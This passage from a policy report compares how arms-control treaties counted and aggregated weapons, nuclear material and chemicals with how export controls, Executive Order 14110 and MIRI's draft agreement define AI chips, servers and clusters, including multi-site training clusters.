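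Warships of 600 tons or less remained exempt. Japan, which was short of destroyer tonnage, designed the *Chidori* class of torpedo boats at 535 tons, with three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, which was too much weight for so small a hull. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and Japan stopped at four of the 20 boats it had planned. France and Italy also built torpedo boats to the 600-ton limit, although some Italian boats exceeded it.

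The exemption did limited damage. All 20 Japanese boats would have added 10,700 tons, about a tenth of the country's destroyer allowance, and they were poor substitutes for destroyers. An exemption for small chips could let through much more than a tenth of a compute limit, because small chips can be combined to match larger ones, whereas 20 torpedo boats could not be combined into a cruiser.

### Why treaties assigned values

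The simplest reason for an attribution rule is that it makes counting possible. The United States could not have verified the number of warheads on every Soviet missile in 1991, but it could count silos. The two sides then only had to agree on how many warheads to count for each type of missile, which they did once, during the negotiations.

Attribution rules also remove the incentive to disguise weapons. An owner gains nothing by pretending that a silo is empty if empty silos count as full, or by claiming that some missiles have one warhead if every missile of a tested type counts as MIRVed. To claim a lower number, the owner has to prove it with something the other side can see, such as a change to an aircraft.

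The resulting totals were wrong, but both sides accepted them because they knew about the errors in advance and the errors affected both. START I kept the bomber discount partly because it was worth about the same to each country. An error that favoured one side would have been harder to agree on, which is why the Soviet Union bargained over the difference between 40% and 50% of throw-weight.

But even a balanced error changes what people build. Under SALT I, a country could add warheads without using up much of its limit by putting more on each missile, and under New START it could do so by putting them on bombers. So the largest errors should fall on the weapons whose growth matters least. The United States made this argument for counting bombers at a discount, and it holds only if bombers are less dangerous than missiles.

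AI hardware rules already use attribution. TPP gives every chip of one model the same score, even if the chip sits in a warehouse or is used only for video games. A wider rule could score servers the same way, so that a server built for eight H100s would count as 126,720 TPP even if the seller shipped it with four. A buyer would then gain nothing by ordering it half empty and filling it later. Aggregation rules could also use assigned values, for example by treating all the chips in one building as a single cluster unless the operator could show that they were not connected. This would put the burden of proof on the operator, as SALT II put it on the owner of a tanker that looked like a bomber.

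### How chips differ from missiles

The comparison between weapons and AI chips is weakest on numbers, because there are far more chips to count. In 2009 the United States had 1,198 missiles and bombers under START I. In 2026 NVIDIA alone will make millions of AI chips, equivalent to about 23 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. A count that missed 1% of the American force would have missed about 12 missiles or bombers, while one that missed 1% of NVIDIA's 2026 production would miss the equivalent of 230,000 H100s, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 1 in September 2024.

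Chips are also small enough to carry by hand, so a rule cannot rely on satellites to find them one by one. Two governments owned every weapon in the START count and had agreed to the rules, while AI chips are commercial goods owned by thousands of companies, which resell them, rent them out and move them between sites. A navy loses little when a treaty counts its missile at eight warheads instead of four, as long as it stays under the treaty's total limit, but a company whose half-empty server counts as full may lose a sale, and it will lobby for an exception. Under export controls, the buyer's government has not agreed to anything, so it has no reason to help make the hardware easy to tell apart.

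Fixed values also suit weapons that change slowly. The State Department's figures for 2009 include only two missile designs, both Russian, that were not on the treaty's 1991 list of existing types. NVIDIA, by contrast, had new chips for China ready about three weeks after the October 2023 rule. Regulators would have to assign chip values continually, and a fair value could become misleading within a year if developers adopted a number format that does not raise a chip's TPP.

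A deeper difference is that the work a thousand chips can do together depends on their network, whereas ten warheads count as ten whether they sit on one missile or on ten. A rule that assigns a value to each chip therefore has to assume something about the links between them. The safe assumption is that the links are perfect, but the rule would then count a thousand office computers as a supercomputer.

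Large AI data centers are the closest equivalent to missile silos because they are few, fixed in place and visible to satellites. But most of the world's AI computing capacity is in chips outside these data centers, and those chips are about as hard to see from above as warheads were.

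## How did treaties deal with small quantities and divided activities?

A silo is hard to divide, but a country can set off ten small nuclear explosions instead of one large one, or take plutonium from a factory a few grams at a time. Treaties that limit such activities need aggregation rules to decide which amounts count together. A 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions adds up explosions that are close in time and space. Nuclear safeguards add up the material in a whole country, and the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly adds up what one plant or site makes.

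### Explosions in a row

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground nuclear weapon test to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that Soviet agencies first wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The negotiators dropped it partly because it would have needed complicated monitoring. They left a blank in the treaty for a single limit, and President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the number in person.

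The limit did not cover nuclear explosions for engineering, which the Soviet Union was using to create underground gas stores and hoped to use to dig canals. A nuclear device for digging is essentially the same as a weapon, so either country could have tested a large weapon and called it a canal project. A second treaty, signed in May 1976, closed this gap by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion.

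Canals were a problem because digging one takes a row of charges that go off almost together. In a 1971 experiment, the Soviet Union fired three 15-kiloton charges as a group. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) therefore has a rule for groups. Two or more explosions form a group if they meet both of these conditions:

- No more than five seconds pass between one explosion and the next.
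- Straight lines of at most 40 kilometres, each joining two of the explosion points, can connect all the points.

A group of explosions may have a total yield, or energy, of up to 1.5 megatons. If the total is above 150 kilotons, the other country must be able to identify each explosion and measure its yield.

The rule does not limit how long a group can last or how far it can stretch. Suppose a country plans a row of twelve 140-kiloton charges, 30 kilometres apart, and fires one every four seconds. The first and last charges are 330 kilometres and 44 seconds apart, but a chain of short steps connects them. All twelve therefore form one group of 1,680 kilotons, which the treaty bans. Small changes to the plan give very different results:

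| Plan | Groups | Largest total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km apart, one every 4 seconds | One | 1,680 kt | No |
| The same, with a 6-second pause after the sixth | Two | 840 kt | Only with measurement of each explosion |
| The same, with a 45 km gap after the sixth | Two | 840 kt | Only with measurement of each explosion |
| 30 km apart, one every minute | None | 140 kt | Yes |

Adding two seconds to one pause halves the total that counts, but this apparently large loophole mattered little for the treaty's purpose. The State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that a group consists of explosions too close together for distant seismic instruments to reliably separate and measure each one. Fred Iklé, who directed the US arms control agency, made the same point in the White House's *Press Conference of Fred Ikle* (1976). From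 a distance, the United States could measure only a group's total yield, so it would not know whether one explosion was far above the limit.

The negotiators worried much more about one large weapon test hidden among smaller explosions than about the combined force of the small ones. A longer pause between explosions solved their problem if it let instruments detect each one separately. With AI chips, the combined power is itself the concern, so a similar rule would have to base its thresholds on what the chips can do together.

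### A higher total in return for inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union reached the 1.5-megaton limit by bargaining. Kissinger (1975) wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the Soviet Union wanted single explosions of several hundred kilotons, preferably 500, for a canal to stabilise the level of the Caspian Sea. The United States had proposed 500 kilotons as the limit for a whole group of explosions. Kissinger recommended privately offering a limit of one megaton per group if the Soviet Union accepted a limit of 150 kilotons per device.

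Soviet negotiators had already proposed allowing larger groups of explosions if each explosion could be distinguished and measured, according to *Telegram 77350 From the Department of State*. Under the 1976 arrangements, American observers could attend any Soviet group explosion above 150 kilotons and measure each charge with their own equipment. Above 500 kilotons, they could also set up a network of seismometers around the site. The Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory.

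The *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* also allowed a group totaling more than 500 kilotons to include at most five charges of 50 kilotons or less. Iklé explained that small explosions were hard to measure accurately, and that a country could use the measurement errors to hide a large test.

For example, a country might declare thirty charges of 20 kilotons each, for a total of 600, when each was really 14 kilotons. If the instruments could not tell the difference, overstating one charge by 6 kilotons would hardly matter, but overstating all thirty would leave room for a 180-kiloton weapon test within the declared total.

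Weapon tests have a different aggregation rule, which the two countries added in 1990 to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). Explosions count as one test, with one combined yield, if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. Because these limits are fixed, the rule cannot combine explosions across a whole region, as the chain rule can. But it can be ambiguous. If three charges go off together in a line, 1.5 kilometres apart, a circle of that size can hold the middle one and either neighbour, but not all three. The definition does not specify which pair to add up.

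Neither country had much occasion to use the group rule. Timerbaev counts 124 Soviet peaceful explosions with 135 devices, so nearly all of them used a single device. The last was in 1988, before the treaty formally entered into force in December 1990, although both countries had already been observing its limits. By then they had replaced the original protocol with a stricter one, which required them to agree on specific procedures before any group explosion above 150 kilotons.

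### How small is a small amount of plutonium?

Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency plans these checks, called safeguards, around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it depends on the enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the enrichment is at least 20%, and 75 kilograms if it is lower.

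The significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*. It is also not a legal limit on ownership. A country may hold many significant quantities for civilian use, and safeguards also apply to much smaller amounts.

Countries can ask for exemptions for small amounts, but there is a limit on the total. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for these safeguards agreements, all the plutonium and enriched uranium exempted under this rule in one country may not exceed one kilogram at any time. The kilogram is a weighted total:

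| Material | Amount that counts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | Weight |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | Weight × enrichment |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | Weight × 5 × enrichment² |

Suppose a university has 0.4 kilograms of plutonium, a company has 2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, and a laboratory has 16 kilograms enriched to 5%. These count as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 kilograms, so together they use up the country's one-kilogram allowance. Another laboratory can get an exemption only if one of these three gives up some of its share. Both uranium formulas give the same result at 20%, so an owner gains nothing by enriching to just below that level.

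The nuclear exemption covers a fixed total, so a thousand laboratories cannot each claim a kilogram. Entry 3A090 of the US chip rule, by contrast, exempts every chip with a TPP below 1,600, however many a customer buys. One kilogram is also only an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium. Natural uranium has a separate and much looser limit of 10 tonnes. That is a full significant quantity, but natural uranium needs a lot of processing before anyone could use it in a bomb.

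The exemption also ends if the owner stores or processes the exempt material together with material under safeguards. A similar rule for AI hardware could exempt small standalone chips but count them once someone connects them to a larger cluster that the rule already covers.

Some reporting rules stop exporters from avoiding a threshold by splitting shipments. A protocol published by the UK government (2024) requires it to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about exports of more than 10 tonnes of certain uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. Smaller exports to the same country within a year are added together, so two shipments of nine tonnes each would have to be reported.

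### Keeping account of the material

The main tool of safeguards is material accounting, which works much like a shop's stocktaking. A country divides its nuclear facilities into "material balance areas", and the operator measures what enters and leaves each area. The steps are:

1. Measure all the material in the area at the start of the period.
2. Add what arrives or is produced, and subtract what leaves or is lost. The result is the book inventory.
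3. Correct it for any differences between the sender's and the receiver's measurements of the same shipment.
4. Measure everything in the area again at the end of the period.
5. Subtract this measurement from the corrected book inventory. The difference is the "material unaccounted for".

For example, a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 380, so its book total is 120. It weighs one delivery at a kilogram less than the sender recorded, which lowers the total to 119. At the end of the year it finds 116 kilograms, so 3 are unaccounted for.

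The missing 3 kilograms could have been stolen, could be stuck in the pipes, or could be the result of inaccurate measurements. Inspectors have to compare the figure with the expected measurement error. A gap of 3 kilograms is alarming if the plant's measurements are normally accurate to within half a kilogram, but means very little if they are accurate only to within 4. Large plants are much harder to check because the same percentage error amounts to more material. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of 0.5% would be 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities.

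The operator's government reports changes in the inventory every month, and the IAEA combines the reports into one inventory for the country. IAEA inspectors check the reports with their own measurements, seals and cameras.

Accounting over a whole period guards against what the agency calls "protracted diversion", which is taking a significant quantity in many small amounts. If a worker removed 160 grams of plutonium a week, each week's loss might be hard to distinguish from measurement error, but after 50 weeks 8 kilograms would be missing from the balance. "Abrupt diversion", in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, calls for more frequent checks, because the thief could have time to build a bomb before the end of the year.

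Under its older inspection goals, the agency looked for the loss of a significant quantity at each facility separately. A country that took 2 kilograms of plutonium from each of four plants would have had enough for a bomb, although no plant had lost a significant quantity. It could also have borrowed material from one plant to fill the gap at another while inspectors were there.

The discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in some countries led to bigger changes. Accounting can only detect when recorded material is missing, and these countries had material that had never been recorded. In the 1990s the IAEA began to consider each country's nuclear programme as a whole, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gave it more information and access.

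AI chips would be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate items with serial numbers, whereas the amount of plutonium stuck in a plant's pipes has to be estimated. But a significant quantity of chips would be harder to define, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI ability, while eight kilograms of plutonium is about as useful for a bomb as it was in the 1970s.

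### Chemicals at one plant or one site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, bans chemical weapons in any amount. It also covers civilian industry, because companies make plastics, pesticides, ink and medicines from some of the same chemicals that armies have used to make poison gas. The convention uses thresholds to decide which civilian producers must be declared and inspected.

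The convention allows a country to have no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents and mustard gas, and only for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to be declared, but their chemicals still count towards the one-tonne limit.

Most other chemicals have no limit on civilian production. The convention sets one threshold for declaring a producer and a higher one for routine inspections. To apply these thresholds, it distinguishes between units, plants and plant sites. A unit is the set of equipment needed to make or use a chemical. A plant is a fairly self-contained building or area with one or more units. A plant site is one or more plants in the same place, under one operational control, together with shared facilities such as offices, laboratories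 and warehouses.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg at one plant | 10 kg at one plant |
| Amiton and PFIB, two highly toxic chemicals | 100 kg at one plant | 1 tonne at one plant |
| Other Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne at one plant | 10 tonnes at one plant |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes at the site |
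| Most unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes at the site | 200 tonnes at the site |

(The schedules are the convention's lists of chemicals. The thresholds apply to yearly amounts of each chemical, except that the 200-tonne figures combine different chemicals. For Schedule 3, that total leaves out any chemical below the 30-tonne line.)

Whether a site must be declared depends as much on where the convention adds up production as on the threshold. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The convention adds up its production within each plant and sets a threshold of one tonne a year. If one plant has two units that each make 800 kilograms a year, its total is 1.6 tonnes and the site must be declared. If the two units are in separate plants, no declaration is needed, even if the plants are next to each other and belong to one company. For unlisted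 organic chemicals, the convention adds up production across the whole site, so three plants that each make 90 tonnes have a total of 270 tonnes, which is above the 200-tonne threshold.

A plant site must be in one place and under one operator, so production can be split across sites by operator or by location. In an industrial park where several companies share a fence and a power station, each company's plants form a separate site. If one company makes 29 tonnes of phosgene at each of ten sites around a country, none of the sites has to be declared, although together they make 290 tonnes.

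Producers below the threshold are exempt from declaration and routine inspection. They are still banned from making weapons, and any member country can request a "challenge inspection" at any location in another member country. But no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years in force, so in practice small producers are supervised mostly by their own governments.

### Which things belong together?

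These treaties use different tests to decide what to add up, and each test can be avoided in a different way:

| Test | Example | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Close together in time and space | Group explosions | Wait longer or move further apart |
| In the same country | Exempt nuclear material | Hide it or keep some of it in another country |
| Under the same operator | Chemical plant sites | Divide the work between companies |

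Distance is a poor guide to whether chips can work together. Two data centers 50 kilometres apart may have a fast fibre link, while two on the same street may have no link at all. A chain rule based on distance could also join every data center around a large city into one group, whoever owned them. Grouping sites by the speed of the links between them would make more sense, and the US rule of November 2026 already counts some linked data centers together. The five-second test is even less suitable, because a training run accumulates computation over weeks or months.

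Companies can't easily avoid a national limit by dividing hardware among firms or buildings, since everything in the country counts. But a national limit requires a complete inventory, which would be a huge task if it included small chips in offices and homes. It also sets no clear limit for individual owners. Once a country has reached its limit, the next purchase exceeds it, whether the buyer is a hospital or a company with a million chips. A company can also rent computing power in another country, where a separate limit would apply.

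Common control helps enforcement by making one organisation responsible. But ownership is easy to rearrange, because a company can set up five subsidiaries much faster than it can build five data centers. The chemical rule reduces this problem because it depends on who operates the plants rather than who owns them. If five companies owned the chips in one cluster and a sixth ran it, the cluster would still have a single operator.

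The treaties also count activities together only when they meet two tests at once. Explosions form a group only if they are close in both time and distance, and chemical plants form a site only if they share both a location and an operator, so failing either test is enough to avoid being counted together. A rule that added chips together if they shared a fast network *or* an operator would be much harder to avoid, but it would also count a company's unconnected office computers together with its data centers.

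## Can the server or the cluster be the unit that is counted?

A server is a convenient unit to count because the manufacturer sells it as a single product and publishes its specifications. An official could add up the performance of the chips inside and compare the total with a limit. A DGX H100 would score 126,720 TPP.

A cluster is closer to what regulators worry about, because it is the machine that trains a model. But owners assemble clusters from servers and cables and can rearrange them later, so a law has to define where one cluster ends and the next begins. US export law, a revoked presidential order and a draft international agreement each do this differently.

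### How big is a server?

The manufacturer decides how many chips to put in one system, and the number varies enormously.

| System | Chips | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 8 | 126,720 | 8 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2.88 million | 182 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 4.62 million | 292 |

A limit of ten systems per customer could therefore mean 80 H100-equivalents or almost 3,000. A limit on the TPP of each server would avoid that problem, but manufacturers could design servers that stay under it. If the limit were 100,000 TPP, NVIDIA could sell a server with six H100s, which would score 95,040. A customer who wanted 240 H100s would buy 40 of these servers instead of 30 with eight chips each, and would pay somewhat more because of the ten extra servers.

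The rule would also have to define "server". Huawei builds the CloudMatrix 384 from 48 servers with eight chips each. Each server has a TPP of about 96,000, so all 48 would fall below a limit of 100,000, although the links between them are almost as fast as the links inside them. A regulator could treat every group of chips joined by very fast links as one server. The CloudMatrix would then count as a single machine, but the rule would need a second threshold for link speed.

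A server limit would still restrict how many chips can share the fastest links. A Blackwell chip has a TPP of about 40,000, so only two would fit in a server under the 100,000 limit. Tensor parallelism across more than two chips would have to use the slower network between servers. That would make training less efficient, but the customer could still buy any number of servers.

### Computers with controlled chips inside

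The Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 4A090 in October 2022 for computers that contain controlled chips. The entry covers a computer based on the chips inside it, not its total performance. For example, the Compute Law Blog explains that a computer falls under 4A090.b if its chips meet the limits in 3A090.b.

This keeps exporters from avoiding the chip rule by installing the chips in a server first. In 2023 the bureau closed a similar gap for products listed elsewhere on the control list, such as encryption equipment, by adding separate paragraphs for those that also meet the AI limits.

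But 4A090 does not control large numbers of weaker chips. It covers a desktop computer with one H100 but would not cover a machine with 100 chips of 1,500 TPP each, even though that machine's total of 150,000 TPP is higher than a DGX H100's.

The bureau already collects the figure it would need to apply a limit to servers. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, anyone applying for a licence to export AI hardware must state the total TPP of each item, which they calculate by adding up the TPP of its chips. The server's classification does not depend on that total.

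Setting a limit per shipment would not help much either. Export law defines a "single shipment" as everything that one exporter sends to one recipient at the same time on the same carrier, even if it comes from several orders. The limit would count servers that travel together, but a customer could stay under it by having some of them sent a week later.

### A supercomputer within a fixed space

Export law does count many servers together in its definition of a supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines one as a computing system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. The 2022 rule also tightened controls on selling items for use in these supercomputers. Such a control can cover chips that are too weak for 3A090, because it depends on the machine the chips are going into.

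Here, "system" covers any combination of equipment and software that "operate together to perform a function", with no minimum speed for the links.

The space is enough for 400 racks, each four feet wide, four feet deep and six and a half feet high. That comes to 6,400 square feet of floor, or about 600 square metres. The space may include the empty floor between racks and may extend over adjacent floors of a building.

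An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so reaching 100 petaFLOP/s takes 1,493 of them. These fit into 187 DGX servers, which need far less room than 400 racks. NVIDIA gives the same speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but the 32-bit limit is twice as high, so reaching it would take twice as many chips.

The 64-bit limit has no fixed conversion to TPP, because AI mostly uses shorter numbers. For H100s, it works out at about 23.6 million TPP. If a manufacturer cut back a chip's 64-bit arithmetic, as NVIDIA did with the H800, a cluster of those chips could have the same TPP but score much lower on the 64-bit test. Chips that handled only 16-bit and shorter numbers would add nothing to the score, much as they add nothing to APP.

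The volume limit separates one dense machine from computers scattered around a city, but the exact figure is arbitrary. An operator could stay just below the limit by putting 186 DGX servers in each block of 400 rack spaces. Housing 100,000 H100s in one hall this way would take about 430,000 square feet, or ten acres, which is expensive but not impossible for a company that can afford the chips.

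Whether it would work depends on how officials drew the boundary. The definition allows them to include empty floor but does not seem to require it, so they might be able to draw the boundary tightly around the racks and leave out the aisles. They would also have to count part of a larger machine as a supercomputer. Otherwise a machine too big for the space could fall outside the definition.

### The cluster in Executive Order 14110

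Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered clusters as well as training runs. It required companies to tell the government where their large clusters were and how much computing power they had, but did not limit their size. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the text in the Federal Register (2023) applied to any cluster that met all of these conditions:

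- The machines are in a single data center.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connects them "transitively".
- Their theoretical speed for training AI is 10^20 operations per second.

"Transitively" means that if server A is linked to server B, and B is linked to server C, then A and C are connected too. The 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions used the same kind of chain to decide which explosions formed a group.

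The speed threshold is hard to convert because the order did not specify a number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, or 1.6 billion TPP. In 8-bit arithmetic, it takes half as many H100s, and about 25,000 would be enough if the company also used NVIDIA's figures with sparsity, which are twice as high. The phrase "for training AI" narrows the choice only slightly, since developers have trained models in both formats.

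In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal excluded sparsity and counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations, but still did not name a number format. It raised the network threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

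Dropping the single-site requirement closed a gap. Under the order, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two linked data centers could have counted them separately, and neither site would have reached 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Under the proposed rule, the two sites would have counted as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough. But cloud companies connect many of their data centers with very fast fibre, so a chain of these links could have made a company's whole network count as one cluster.

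The higher network threshold, 300 gigabits per second, had the opposite effect. NVIDIA's standard design uses links of 400 gigabits per second, so an operator could have avoided the threshold by reducing that speed by a quarter. In the earlier example of 1,000 small chips, 200 gigabits per second (25 gigabytes) for each chip was enough to keep them from waiting for data. A cluster large enough to reach 10^20 operations per second would usually need more, but the example shows that a network slower than 300 gigabits per second can still be useful for training.

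Neither text specified whether the figure applied to one cable or to all the cables between two machines. If it applied to one cable, an operator could have run four 100-gigabit cables side by side instead of one 400-gigabit cable.

### A limit of 16 H100s

The strictest definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs and require countries to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

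A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP, if the chips meet at least one of these conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Their owner has networked them "to perform workloads together".

Two DGX H100 servers contain exactly 16 chips, so they stay within the limit, but three in one building exceed it. A single NVL72 far exceeds it.

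The draft adds up TPP across chips and sets no per-chip minimum, so it covers the case that the US chip rule misses. An owner could keep 168 chips of 1,500 TPP each in one building, but the 169th would take the total over the limit.

On a common scale, the definitions are very far apart:

| Definition | Threshold | H100s needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer in export law | 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits | 1,493 | Controls on sales for that use |
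| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 at 16 bits, 50,500 at 8 bits | Report to the government |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | More than 16 | Declared site and monitoring |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the order's threshold is about 6,300 times MIRI's. The order was meant to give the government information about a few very large companies, whereas MIRI wants nobody to have enough unmonitored hardware to train a dangerous model.

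### Is 16 the right number?

MIRI chose 16 mainly because of how long training would take. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic":

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

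10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 63 million seconds, or about two years

The same cluster would reach 10^22 in about a week. Its owner could therefore run small experiments without supervision, but would have to run the cluster continuously for two years to reach the banned level.

If developers learned to train well with 4-bit numbers, a two-year training run would take one year on chips that have the same total TPP but also support that format.

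MIRI also wanted a limit that wouldn't affect ordinary people. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and very few individuals owned that many. Nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

A limit of 16 H100s looks much too low for some purposes. By 2025 the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand years, and the resulting models had not caused a catastrophe. If governments only wanted training such a model to take at least 50 years, even with algorithms that made training ten times as efficient, they could allow 32 H100s, or 64 if the chips trained in 16-bit.

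Memory also limits the owner of a small cluster. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the largest models. Engineers can move some of the data to slower memory, but training then takes even longer.

Most of this disagreement is about the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. If that is the right ceiling, 64 H100s are too many, because they could reach it in six months. MIRI set the ceiling slightly below the computation used to train leading models such as DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave room for better algorithms. Someone who would allow larger training runs can allow larger clusters too.

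Better algorithms could also make a limit of 16 H100s too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. To offset that, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as hardware. It also lets the head of the agreement's technical body change the cluster limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

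MIRI already considers a cut from 16 H100s to eight possible. The website If Anyone Builds It has a version of the draft with a note describing 16 as twice the "clearly-safe" limit in the accompanying book.

### Location, links and joint use

Location is the easiest of these conditions to check, since an inspector can visit a building and count the chips. But chips in the same building may be unrelated. MIRI's definition would seem to treat three DGX H100 servers in an office block as one cluster, even if each belonged to a different company. It would also seem to treat 51 gaming computers in a university building as a cluster, if each had a graphics card with a TPP of 5,000. The draft counts graphics processors as AI chips and does not require them to have one owner.

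Bandwidth is a better measure of what chips can do together. Scher and colleagues picked 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. However, the draft adds up the bandwidth between all the servers in a set, and that total grows with the number of servers. Read literally, the rule could cover 51 gamers in separate homes, each with a one-gigabit connection. Applying the threshold to each connection would fit MIRI's explanation better.

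An inspector can measure bandwidth, but the operator can change it by replacing network cards or altering a switch's settings. This is one reason to count the installed equipment instead of the speed on the day of the inspection. Such a rule would work like the START rule that counted empty silos as full. The draft treats broken chips similarly, counting them as working until inspectors certify their destruction. But bandwidth is hard to define, which helped discourage the bureau from using it in 2006 and still makes the wording of more recent rules unclear.

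Regulators care about joint use, but it is the hardest thing to observe. A cloud company may rent half of its chips to one customer in the morning and all of them to another at night, and both arrangements could look the same from outside the building. The word "workloads" is also vague. If a company runs copies of one finished model in ten cities, the copies may not exchange data, but they serve the same users. An official could reasonably count them as one cluster or as ten.

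Executive Order 14110 required all of its conditions to be met, as the treaties on explosions and chemicals did, so an operator could avoid coverage by failing to meet any one of them. MIRI's definition requires only one condition besides the size limit, so it also covers the office block and the university.

The draft also bans countries from splitting up a cluster to get below the limit, and from moving small sets of chips between sites to avoid monitoring. It would be harder to stop someone from building up a cluster slowly. The draft calls for "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, and its notes apply this only to sales above one H100-equivalent. Ten chips of 1,500 TPP add up to slightly less than that, so a buyer could get 170 of them, enough to exceed the cluster limit, in 17 purchases of ten.

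Two groups of 16 H100s in different cities, joined by an ordinary internet connection, are an even harder case. Because they are in separate places and their link is slower than 25 gigabits per second, they would count together under MIRI's definition only if someone could show that they were working on the same job.

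## What if the chips that train one model are in different places?

With older methods, two groups of 16 H100s in different cities would be a poor way to train one model, because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for gradients. This is now less of a problem for two reasons. Companies join distant data centers with very fast fibre, mainly because one site cannot get enough electricity, and this weakens rules that define a cluster by its location. Researchers have also learned to train with much less communication, so a slow connection can be enough, which weakens rules that define a cluster by the speed of its links.

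### One machine in several buildings

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, has hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips as functioning as a single machine. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of the cluster, which did useful work more than 85% of the time during the main part of training. The company plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips.

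According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), the network that joins the company's data centers can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. Even the lower figure is 640,000 times the 25 gigabits per second in MIRI's definition of a cluster. The links are still a compromise, because the networks inside the buildings can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the connections out of them can carry.

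Other linked sites are much further apart. Microsoft has joined data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so that they can train one model together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the availability of land and power as the reason for spreading the work, and its *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

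By late 2026, it was becoming normal to build clusters that span several sites. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes Meta's "scale-across" networks for such clusters, including regional backbones for longer distances. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on similar networks, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). Smaller customers can buy access to a linked cluster. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on two data centers 83 kilometres apart that WhiteFibre presents to customers as one cluster. According to the company, the link carries 136 terabits per second and a signal's round trip takes 0.9 milliseconds.

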